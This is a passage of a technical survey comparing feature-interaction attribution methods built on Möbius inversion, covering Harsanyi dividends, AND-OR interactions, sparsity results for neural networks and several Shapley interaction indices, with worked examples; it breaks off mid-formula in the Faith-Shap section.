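# Decomposing feature interactions by Möbius inversion: Harsanyi dividends, Shapley indices, functional ANOVA and partial information decomposition compared

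## Coalitions, value functions and Möbius inversion

A feature interaction is the part of a model's output that several inputs produce jointly and none produces alone. Feature attribution, the branch of explainable AI that studies which inputs drove a prediction, mostly gives each input one score, while interaction methods also score pairs, triples and larger sets. Four families of interaction methods developed in different fields: Harsanyi dividends and Shapley interaction indices in cooperative game theory, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) in statistics, and partial information decomposition in information theory. All four use Möbius inversion, an algebraic method for recovering separate contributions from cumulative totals.

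Scoring features one at a time can mislead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "Her acting never fails to impress" positive. Methods that score words individually give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither is a word of praise, and masking "never" changes the label to negative.

For example, suppose that with the other four words held fixed, the positive score is 3 with both words present, −2 with only one of them, and 1 with neither. Adding "never" lowers the score by 3 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 5 when "fails" is present. The average is +1, and by symmetry "fails" gets +1 too. These averages add up to 2, the total rise in the score when both words are added, but they don't show that adding either word alone lowers the score.

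Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, using a model of California house prices. For one property with a predicted price of about $454,000, longitude and latitude each had a positive score when the method scored features singly. When it also scored pairs, latitude's own contribution disappeared, and the method instead credited the combination of longitude and latitude, which places the property in San Francisco.

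How much of an output should go to a pair of features, and how much to each feature in it, depends first on what the model does when a feature is missing.

### Coalitions and removal

Write N for the set of all n features. A coalition is a subset S of N that the analyst keeps while removing the rest. A value function, or game, is a function v that gives every coalition a number. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so ten features already mean 1,024 values. The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, where, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out, the features are players and v(S) is what a group of them achieves together. A "feature" can be a word, a column of a table, a whole document or a patch of an image, and the same definitions work for internal components of a network. (Notation varies: Kang and colleagues at first let S name the masked words instead of the kept ones.)

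Most trained models cannot run with an input missing, so in practice removing a feature means replacing its value. There are three standard ways to do this. Let F be the model, x the input under study, x_S the part of x that is kept, and −S the removed features.

Baseline removal sets the removed features to fixed values b, such as zeros, averages or a mask token:

v(S) = F(x_S, b_−S)

Marginal removal draws them from the data without regard to the kept features, and averages the outputs:

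v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)]

Conditional removal draws them from the distribution they have given the kept values:

v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

If we keep the San Francisco house's latitude and remove its longitude, baseline removal might insert the average longitude of the dataset. Marginal removal uses the longitudes of all the houses, including those in San Diego, but San Diego's longitude at San Francisco's latitude is in Nevada. Conditional removal uses only the longitudes of Californian houses at San Francisco's latitude.

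Baseline removal needs the least computation, at one model call per coalition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that only baseline removal allows exact computation of v(S), although the choice of baseline can be somewhat arbitrary. Marginal and conditional removal need averages over many draws, and conditional removal also needs an estimate of the conditional distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Marginal and conditional removal agree in general only when the features are independent, and their differences matter a good deal for functional ANOVA.

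### What the game measures

Removing the features outside S yields a restricted prediction F_S(x), the model's output with only S kept. How to compute a value for S from this prediction is a separate choice, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) distinguish three games for it in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

- The local game values one prediction: v(S) = F_S(x) at a chosen input x.
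- The sensitivity game values the variance of the predictions across the data: v(S) = Var[F_S(X)].
- The risk game values predictive performance: v(S) is minus the expected loss of F_S against the true labels.

For a classifier, the value in the local game is usually the score of one class. A language model's text output must first be converted to a number. Kang and colleagues take the model's answer to the full prompt and measure how probable that answer is under each masked prompt, using the negative log-perplexity.

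A fourth game sets v(S) = I(X_S;Y), the mutual information between the kept features and a target Y. It is closely related to the risk game. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines predictive power as the reduction in loss compared with always giving the mean prediction. It shows that, under cross-entropy loss and conditional removal, the predictive power of an optimal model equals I(X_S;Y). For an ordinary trained model the two can differ, because the model may not use all the information in the features.

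### Discrete derivatives

With a game in hand, the simplest question is what one feature i adds to a coalition T that lacks it:

Δ_i(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

For two features, take what they add jointly and subtract what each adds by itself:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

In the film sentence, where T is the other four words, this is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8. Adding either word alone lowers the score by 3 points, and their interaction adds 8, so adding both raises the score by 2. This describes "never fails" much better than assigning +1 to each word.

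For three features the same subtraction has to take out the pairs too:

Δ_ijk(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j,k}) − v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i,k}) − v(T ∪ {j,k}) + v(T ∪ {i}) + v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T ∪ {k}) − v(T)

It may be easier to read this as Δ_ij(T ∪ {k}) − Δ_ij(T), the amount by which the arrival of k changes the interaction of i and j. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, builds interactions in this way, differentiating repeatedly with respect to binary variables, where a derivative is just the value at 1 minus the value at 0. In general, the discrete derivative of a set S at a coalition T that contains none of its members is

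Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S

and it takes 2^|S| values of the game to compute.

In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) give the usual reading of an interaction's sign, in which a positive value indicates synergy, a negative value indicates redundancy, and zero means that the effects add. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only together. But when Fumagalli and colleagues computed the sensitivity game for a California housing model, with marginal removal, the same pair had a negative value, which they interpreted as redundancy.

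The choice of game alone can produce such a difference, so a statement that two features "interact" is incomplete without the game. Let F = x₁ + x₂, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. In the local game with marginal removal, the features do not interact at any input, because F is a plain sum. In the sensitivity game, either feature alone has value 1, but both together have value 0.2, because their movements mostly cancel. The discrete derivative at the empty coalition is then 0.2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.8.

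It also needs the coalition T. Harsanyi dividends take T to be empty, whereas Shapley interaction indices average over every possible T.

### Partial orders and Rota's theorem

The alternating signs in these formulas are one case of a more general rule, which partial information decomposition requires. A partial order on a set is a relation ≤ with three properties: every element satisfies a ≤ a; if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c; and if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are the same. Some pairs may be incomparable. Coalitions ordered by inclusion are an example, in which {latitude} lies below {latitude, longitude} while {latitude} and {longitude} are incomparable. This order is also a lattice, meaning that any two elements have a least upper bound (here their union) and a greatest lower bound (their intersection). The subset lattice on n features can be drawn as an n-dimensional cube whose corners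 are the coalitions and whose edges each add one feature.

Every partial order with finitely many elements between any two of its members has a Möbius function μ. For T ≤ S a recursion defines it:

μ(S,S) = 1, and μ(T,S) = −Σ μ(T,R), summed over all R with T ≤ R < S

Elsewhere μ is 0. For finite orders, the entry *Möbius inversion* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics equivalently describes μ as the inverse of the matrix with a 1 wherever one element lies below or equals another.

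For subsets T ⊆ S on the cube, the recursion gives μ(T,S) = −1 when S has one more element than T. When S has two more elements, μ(T,S) = −(1 − 1 − 1) = 1, because T contributes 1 and the two sets in between contribute −1 each. When S has three more, μ(T,S) = −(1 − 3 + 3) = −1. The pattern continues, and in general μ(T,S) = (−1)^(|S|−|T|).

Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, made this function the centre of a general theory. His inversion theorem states that, on any finite partial order,

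v(S) = Σ m(T) over all T ≤ S, for every S,

holds if and only if

m(S) = Σ μ(T,S) v(T) over all T ≤ S, for every S.

The theorem also covers many infinite orders. For subsets, it can be proved by substituting the first sum into the second. Each contribution m(R) then appears once for every coalition T between R and S, with a plus or minus sign. If R is smaller than S, exactly half of these terms have a plus sign, so they cancel and only m(S) remains.

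For subsets, m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), which is the discrete derivative Δ_S at the empty coalition. Each game has exactly one set of these coefficients. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, write the inversion as a recursion that is easier to calculate by hand, in which a coalition's coefficient is its value minus the coefficients of all its proper subsets.

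Here is an invented house-price game with three features, in thousands of dollars.

| Coalition kept | v(S) | Contributions from below | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| latitude | 210 | 200 | 10 |
| longitude | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| income | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| latitude, longitude | 300 | 200 + 10 + 20 = 230 | 70 |
| latitude, income | 260 | 200 + 10 + 50 = 260 | 0 |
| longitude, income | 260 | 200 + 20 + 50 = 270 | −10 |
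| all three | 330 | 200 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 70 + 0 − 10 = 340 | −10 |

The signed formula gives the same answer for the last row: 330 − 300 − 260 − 260 + 210 + 220 + 250 − 200 = −10. Summing coefficients recovers the original values: all eight add up to 330, and the coefficients of any smaller coalition and its subsets add up to that coalition's value.

Most of the effect of location, 70 out of 100, belongs to latitude and longitude jointly. Latitude and income do not interact, while longitude and income overlap slightly. The triple's coefficient is −10 because the interaction of latitude and longitude is 70 with income removed and 330 − 260 − 260 + 250 = 60 with income kept. Knowing the income therefore makes the exact location slightly less valuable. Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0, which could be achieved here by subtracting 200 from every value. This would change only the first coefficient.

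A feature can also matter when its own coefficient is zero. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives a two-feature game in which the second feature has influence only through the pair's coefficient. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models. It computes the coefficients from masked inputs and sums them to reconstruct a model's output on any masked version of the text.

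Rota credited Weisner, Philip Hall and Ward with earlier statements of the inversion formula. August Möbius published the original version, for whole numbers ordered by divisibility, in 1832. Rota compared the formula to the fundamental theorem of calculus. On the integers in their usual order, it recovers a function from its running sums by taking differences between neighbouring sums, which is a discrete form of that theorem. Möbius inversion generalises this differencing to any partial order.

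Jansma (2025), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, argues that the interactions between a system's parts depend on the chosen order. One can order the system's subsets by inclusion or its partitions by refinement, and the theorem gives different but equally exact contributions. The algebra doesn't determine which order suits a given question. Three of the four methods use subsets, while partial information decomposition uses a larger lattice of antichains, which are collections of sets in which no set contains another.

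### Entropy and mutual information

Partial information decomposition also needs some information theory. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log p, so rare outcomes have high surprisal. The entropy H(X) of a variable is its average surprisal, a measure of how uncertain its value is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information

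I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average. It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. X may also stand for several variables at once, as in I(X₁,X₂;Y).

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) gives the example of two coin flips and the question of whether the number of heads is even. If the coins are fair, neither flip alone carries any information about the answer, but the two together determine it and so provide one bit. The game v(S) = I(X_S;Y) therefore has value 0 for the empty set and for each single coin, and 1 for the pair. Möbius inversion on subsets assigns the whole bit to the pair.

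The four methods decompose different objects. Harsanyi dividends decompose the value v(S) of every coalition S in a game v, from the empty coalition to the full set N. Shapley interaction indices start from the same game, and the versions that satisfy the efficiency axiom divide the single difference v(N) − v(∅) among small sets of features. Functional ANOVA decomposes a function F into terms that are also functions of the inputs, and each term becomes a number only at a particular input or after averaging over many. Partial information decomposition decomposes the mutual information I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) between all the sources and a target. This mutual information is a property of their joint probability distribution, so a model is involved only if its inputs, internal activations or outputs are among the variables.

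## Harsanyi dividends, the raw interaction coefficients

The most direct of the four methods applies Möbius inversion to the coalitions of a game and reports the coefficients as they are. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who used them in a 1963 model of bargaining among many players. The dividend of a coalition S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

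and the dividends inside any coalition T add up to its value:

v(T) = Σ m(S), summed over all S ⊆ T

The second formula also shows why a game has only one set of dividends. If we take the coalitions in order of size, each coalition's value fixes exactly one new dividend.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) lists seven further properties. One is linearity, which means that if a game is the sum of two others, each of its dividends is the sum of the corresponding dividends in those games. Another is that a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition takes part in no interactions.

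### Dividends as AND patterns

In the reconstruction formula, m(S) counts towards v(T) only if T contains every member of S. Let xᵢ be 1 if the analyst keeps feature i and 0 otherwise. Then

v(x) = Σ m(S) · Π xᵢ, with the sum over all S ⊆ N and the product over the features i in S

Each product is a logical AND, because it equals 1 only when all the features in S are present. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls these functions the AND basis.

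In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed the dividends of "Her acting never fails to impress" for BERT, an older language model, after training on film reviews. The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative dividend, and the pair had a strongly positive one. All the dividends summed to a score of 0.98. Masking "never" removes every dividend that includes it, which left a sum of −0.96.

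The expansion exists for any function, including a table of 1,024 random numbers. A large dividend for "never" and "fails" describes how masking those words changes the output, but it doesn't show that the network contains a component that detects the phrase.

### AND and OR bases

Suppose that v is 1 when all n features are present and 0 otherwise. Then m(N) = 1 and every other dividend is zero. Now suppose instead that v is 1 as soon as any feature is present, which is a logical OR. An OR is 1 unless every feature is absent, so we can write it as 1 − Π(1 − xᵢ) and multiply out. For three features this gives

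x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

The OR of n features has a nonzero dividend for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets, equal to 1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. For ten features, that is 1,023 nonzero dividends. The AND of ten features is equally simple to describe in words but has only one, so the number of nonzero dividends measures only how simple a function is to build out of ANDs. Other bases have similar limitations. Erginbas and colleagues note that an AND of d features has 2^d nonzero coefficients in the Fourier basis.

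To deal with ORs, Li and Zhang define a second kind of coefficient. Their example is the review "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the sentiment negative. For a nonempty set S, the OR interaction is

m_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L), summed over all L ⊆ S

where N∖L is the coalition of all features outside L. To reconstruct v(T), one starts from v(∅) and adds the OR interactions of all sets that share at least one member with T. These coefficients are unique too. In this basis the OR of ten features has a single nonzero coefficient, and the AND of ten features has 1,023.

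### Swapping the baseline

The choice of baseline, the fixed values that replace removed features, can turn one kind of pattern into the other. One example is F(x₁,x₂) = x₁x₂, which is an AND when the inputs are 0 or 1.

| Baseline | Input | m(∅) | m₁ | m₂ | m₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | (1, 1) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

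In the first row, the pair's dividend accounts for the whole output. The second row swaps input and baseline, so removing a feature sets it to 1, and the empty coalition has value 1. Keeping either feature at 0 lowers the output to 0, so each feature has a dividend of −1. Keeping both at 0 also lowers the output to 0, so the pair's dividend is +1, which corrects for counting the drop twice. The pair has the same dividend in both rows, although the output needs both features in the first row and either feature alone can reduce it to 0 in the second.

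Fumagalli and colleagues give a general formula that covers this case. For F = x₁x₂ and baseline b, the pair's dividend is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) and the first feature's own dividend is b₂(x₁ − b₁). The single-feature dividends are therefore zero when the baseline is zero and nonzero for almost any other baseline, even though the function is the same.

To get a game's OR interactions, we make the same swap of kept and removed features, compute the dividends of the resulting game and reverse their signs. For the AND in the first row, the OR interactions are (1, 1, −1).

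### Reading sparse dividends as concepts

A network with n input features has 2ⁿ dividends for each input. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that only a few of these are large in trained networks, and that each large dividend can count as a symbolic concept.

In the first experiments, reported in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) studied small text classifiers, image classifiers and models of tabular data that are now mainly of historical interest. For most of them, 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output. The researchers also tested functions with known patterns, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. The dividends identified the right sets every time, while the original Shapley interaction index (SII) had an overlap score of 0.61 out of 1. This was an easy test for dividends, because the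 true patterns were ANDs. In a harder test, on networks trained to learn functions built from ANDs and ORs, the dividends scored 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for SII.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, asked whether such coefficients can properly be called concepts. They acknowledged that the dividend might be only a mathematical transformation that gives the correct total. Their inputs had few features, such as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board or nine labelled parts of a 3D motorbike. They counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one, and found about 20 to 80 salient dividends per input.

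They then checked whether the same dividends recur across inputs and networks. With a stricter threshold of 10%, a list of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient dividends across inputs of one category. When two networks had learned the same task, between 50% and 95% of the salient dividends in one were also salient in the other, and the share rose with the size of the dividends. For randomly chosen sets, the share was usually below 5%. A salient dividend also tended to push the classification in the same direction across inputs.

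When Li and Zhang trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs, fewer dividends recurred across inputs. In another experiment they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, and networks that could solve the task by colour alone had weak interactions between image patches. The dividends still added up exactly to the output in all these cases, so any evidence for concepts must come from sparsity and recurrence.

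### The sparsity proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out conditions under which few dividends can be large. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of m features. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- No interaction has an order above some limit M.
- ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more of the input.
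- Confidence does not collapse under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

With p = 1, for example, half of the features must give at least half of the average score.

The proof works with totals. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A random coalition of m features contains a given set of k features with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the reconstruction formula over coalitions of size m therefore gives

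ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m,k)/C(n,k), summed over k from 1 to m

If the averages on the left are well behaved, the totals A(k) cannot be very large. Ren and colleagues show that these totals grow roughly like n^p, with a correction to the exponent. But a total can be small even when many dividends are large, if positive and negative ones cancel. The bound on the number of salient dividends therefore has the uncancelled share of the total in its denominator, so it is weak when that share is close to zero.

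They checked the assumptions on three older language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences with ten selected words each. In 85% to 90% of sentences, average confidence rose steadily with the number of words kept, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, about 30 to 50 were salient, well under the theoretical bounds of about 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the second assumption had more salient interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, but this is still a small share. The limit M was 9, so the first assumption excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

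The paper also lists functions with many large dividends. One is parity, where the output depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Another is an OR over many features, as when any one of many blue patches is enough to recognise the sky. Ren and colleagues reply that such an OR is a single concept, and that removing it is likely to leave sparse dividends.

### Combining AND and OR interactions

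Li and Zhang had already proposed a way to do this. They split the game into two parts,

v_AND(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_OR(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

and compute ordinary dividends from the first part and OR interactions from the second. The numbers γ(T), one for each coalition, are free. An optimiser chooses them to make the sum of the absolute values of all interactions as small as possible, which tends to set many interactions to zero.

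This solves the problem of the sky, but the coefficients are no longer unique, because there are now about twice as many of them as there are values of v. For example, the additive function x₁ + x₂ has a dividend of 1 for each feature and no interaction. But the OR of the two features plus their AND is the same function, since both equal the number of features present. Both descriptions use two coefficients with a total absolute size of 2, so the optimiser does not favour the one without interactions.

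Most of the group's recent work uses the combined method. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) applied it to image networks, a network for 3D shapes and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each input had nine or ten features. The average number of salient interactions was between 10 and 79, depending on the model, out of about 2,000 possible, and it changed little with model size. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. The researchers had computed the interactions from those same masked inputs, so this R² measures how well the outputs compress and does not test the interactions on new coalitions.

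They also replaced the assumptions of the older proof. The order of interactions is no longer limited, but the average output must still rise with the number of features. It must also rise smoothly, with a second difference that never exceeds c/n in size for some constant c. From the sequence of average outputs, they calculate M, the smallest sum of the absolute values of the per-order interaction totals that fits the sequence within a tolerance ε. (This M is unrelated to the earlier limit on order.) If η is the share of the interactions' absolute size that survives cancellation within each order, then the interactions' absolute values add up to M/η, and at most M/(ηε) interactions can exceed ε in absolute value.

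This argument is neater, but the share η still has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues found an average η of 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for image networks. η was above 0.1 for 97% of the language model inputs and 87% of the images. Cancellation was therefore limited in the networks they tested, but this has not been proved for other networks.

The same interactions also recurred across photographs. For a network that detects eyeglasses, 100 interactions between nine parts of the face covered 83% of the salient interactions in individual photographs. For motorbikes the figure was 69%. To see which interactions generalise, the researchers trained two image networks on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the first-order effects appeared in both networks, but only 33% of the sixth-order effects did.

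Other papers from 2026 use the method as a tool. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports that an input typically has no more than about 50 noticeable interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the same decomposition to changes in a prompt's wording.

### Objections from the set-up

Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledged that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and that how best to choose the baseline was an open problem. They learned baseline values that make the dividends sparser, within a narrow range around each feature's average. Any baseline gives an exact reconstruction, so this does not reduce faithfulness, but part of the reported sparsity comes from optimising the baseline for it. The same is true of the free numbers in the AND-OR split. *Defining and Extracting generalizable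 interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) partly addresses this concern, since its optimised interactions were sparser than plain dividends and also generalised better across networks.

The selection of features matters at least as much. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, picked the ten with the highest average activation, and left the other 15 in place throughout, so the "empty" coalition contained more than half of the blocks. The resulting AND coefficients are therefore discrete derivatives evaluated with those 15 blocks present, and a different choice of blocks could give different coefficients. For text, they chose meaningful words and phrases by hand, so it is less surprising that the interactions look meaningful.

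Selecting features keeps the computation manageable, because using all 25 blocks would require more than 33 million masked versions of each image. Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring blocks into 13 larger features to check their assumptions about average outputs on whole images. Outside the group, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed all the dividends for three models with about 20 features each, and needed a few thousand of them to bring R² close to 1. That is well under 1% of the roughly one million possible dividends, which supports the claim of sparsity, but it is still too many to read as a list of concepts.

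### Small noise

The dividend of a large set adds and subtracts many outputs, so small amounts of noise in those outputs accumulate. Ren and colleagues point out that if each output carries independent noise with variance σ², the noise in m(S) has variance 2^|S|·σ². Its standard deviation is 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten features, so a standard deviation of 0.01 in the outputs becomes 0.32 in the tenth-order dividend. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also warns that high-order interactions are especially sensitive to small noise.

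Adding up all the dividends cancels these errors and recovers the original outputs. But an analyst who keeps only the large dividends may keep some that are large only because of noise. Kang and colleagues gave this as the reason for using the Fourier basis in SPEX, their method for long inputs. They wrote that an earlier algorithm for finding sparse dividends failed in practice because the AND basis amplified noise. AND functions of nested sets overlap, whereas Fourier functions are orthogonal.

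The Shanghai group deals with this by tolerating small errors. Li and Zhang let the reconstructed outputs differ from the real ones by up to 5% of the gap between v(N) and v(∅), which allows the optimiser to remove small interactions. Zhang and colleagues later used a tolerance of 2% of the average gap. This makes the explanation more stable but may also discard small, real effects.

### Whether sparse dividends are concepts

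The hardest objection is that sparsity may be weak evidence of how a network works internally. Both proofs use only the outputs on masked inputs, and Ren, Gao and colleagues themselves attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture. Any system whose confidence rises smoothly as it receives more of the input would tend to have sparse dividends, whether or not it works with symbols.

Recurrence across networks is better evidence, because the algebra does not require it. But dividends depend only on outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every masked input have the same dividends, even if their internal workings differ. The experiments show that networks trained on the same task respond to masking in similar ways, and that a short list of patterns describes much of this behaviour.

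The group itself sometimes comes close to this view. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees a match with the concepts of human cognition. Zhang and colleagues describe AND-OR interactions as one of the possible representations, not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network architecture for which the AND reading is literally true. Each unit takes a weighted sum of selected units in earlier layers and outputs zero unless all of those units are active. Each unit therefore depends on a particular set of inputs, and masking any one of them sets its output to zero. Treated as a game of its own, a unit has a single nonzero dividend, which belongs to that set and equals the unit's activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units,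 so the dividend of a set is the sum of the weighted activations of all units with that input set. A single run of the network yields every dividend, and with them the exact Shapley values, which divide each dividend equally among the inputs in its set.

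## Shapley interaction indices and the axioms that separate them

Even a sparse game can have dozens of large dividends, some of them for sets of six or more features. Shapley interaction indices shorten this list. The analyst picks a maximum order k, usually 2 or 3, and the index distributes the dividend of every larger set among sets of at most k features. There are several rules for doing this, and they can give the same pair of features different scores in the same game, sometimes with opposite signs.

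### The Shapley value as an equal split

With k = 1, only single features receive scores, and the standard rule is the one Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all S that contain i

so the members of each set share its dividend equally. In the invented house-price game, latitude keeps its own dividend of 10, takes half of the 70 that belongs to latitude and longitude, and takes a third of the −10 that belongs to all three features. Its Shapley value is 10 + 35 − 3.3 = 41.7. Longitude gets 46.7 and income 41.7. The three values add up to 130, the difference between the full coalition's 330 and the empty coalition's 200.

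Four axioms lead to this rule and no other:

- Linearity: the scores of a sum of two games are the sums of their scores, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount to a coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

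The proof starts from a unanimity game, which has value 1 when a coalition contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero dividend is m(T) = 1. Features outside T are dummies, so they score zero. The t members of T have equal scores by symmetry, and these add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member scores 1/t. Every game is a constant plus a sum of unanimity games multiplied by their dividends, so linearity extends the equal split to all games.

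Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the same quantity as the outcome of a random process. Features join one at a time in a random order, and each gets the change in value that its arrival causes. In a unanimity game the value jumps when the last member of T arrives, and each member is last in 1/t of the orders. Averaging over all orders gives the more familiar formula

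φ(i) = Σ |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n! · Δ_i(T), summed over all T that do not contain i

### One equation for two unknowns

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the axioms to larger sets by requiring that symmetric features be interchangeable within any set, that every set containing a dummy score zero, and that all the scores from order 1 to order k add up to v(N) − v(∅). Even with linearity as the fourth axiom, these conditions no longer determine the scores.

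The unanimity game shows why. With k = 2, the dummy axiom gives zero to every set that reaches outside T. By symmetry, all single members of T have one common score a, and all pairs within T have another, b. Efficiency then requires

t·a + ½t(t − 1)·b = 1

which is one equation for two unknowns. For a set of four features it becomes 4a + 6b = 1, and any value of a will do if b compensates for it.

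An index therefore needs a further condition, and researchers disagree about which one is natural. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) called the choice an open research question in *SHAP-IQ*, where they also used an older theorem by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens that narrows it. Any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy is a weighted sum of the discrete derivatives Δ_S(T), with weights that depend only on the sizes of the two sets. The theorem leaves open how much weight small and large coalitions should get.

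### Five indices

**The Shapley interaction index (SII)**, which Grabisch and Roubens defined for sets of any size in 1999, stays closest to the random process. It fuses the members of S into one artificial player, lets all players join in random order, and evaluates Δ_S at the coalition that precedes the fused player. In a unanimity game on T, this derivative is 1 if the other t − s members of T have already arrived, and 0 if they have not. The fused player comes last among these t − s + 1 players with probability 1/(t − s + 1), so

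SII(S) = Σ m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all T ⊇ S

The extra condition, the recursive axiom, requires the score for a pair i, j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. SII satisfies this axiom but not efficiency. Its single-feature scores are the Shapley values, which already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding the pair scores generally changes the total.

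**k-SII**, also called n-Shapley values, restores efficiency. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg introduced the general version in 2023. It keeps SII at the top order k and corrects the scores below it, using weights from the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6. For k = 2 the correction is

k-SII(i) = φ(i) − ½ Σ SII(ij), summed over all other features j

Fumagalli and colleagues note in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that no other weights make the corrected scores efficient. But these scores violate the recursive axiom, because a single feature's score is no longer its Shapley value.

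**The Shapley-Taylor index**, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, replaces the recursive axiom with an interaction distribution axiom. In a unanimity game on T, any smaller subset of T with fewer than k members must score zero. A large interaction can then go only to sets of exactly k features, and by symmetry they share it equally. Sets below order k simply keep their dividends. For sets of order k,

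ST(S) = Σ m(T)/C(|T|,k), summed over all T ⊇ S

since T has C(|T|,k) subsets with k members. The name comes from the Taylor series, in which the lower terms are derivatives at the starting point and a final term absorbs the remainder.

**Faith-Shap** starts from prediction. For any coalition S, add up the scores of all the sets inside S, including a constant v(∅) for the empty set, and call the result v̂(S). Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimise

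Σ μ(S)·(v(S) − v̂(S))², with μ(S) = 1/C(n−2, |S|−1)

over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, where v̂ must be exact. For k = 1 the solution is the Shapley value, a result that dates from 1988. Tsai and colleagues proved that, among indices that minimise a weighted squared error of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies all four axioms. It gives up both the recursive and the interaction distribution axioms. In terms of dividends, with s and t for the sizes of S and T,

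FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · s/(k+s) · C(k,s) · Σ m(T) · C(t−1,k)/C(t+k−1,k+s)

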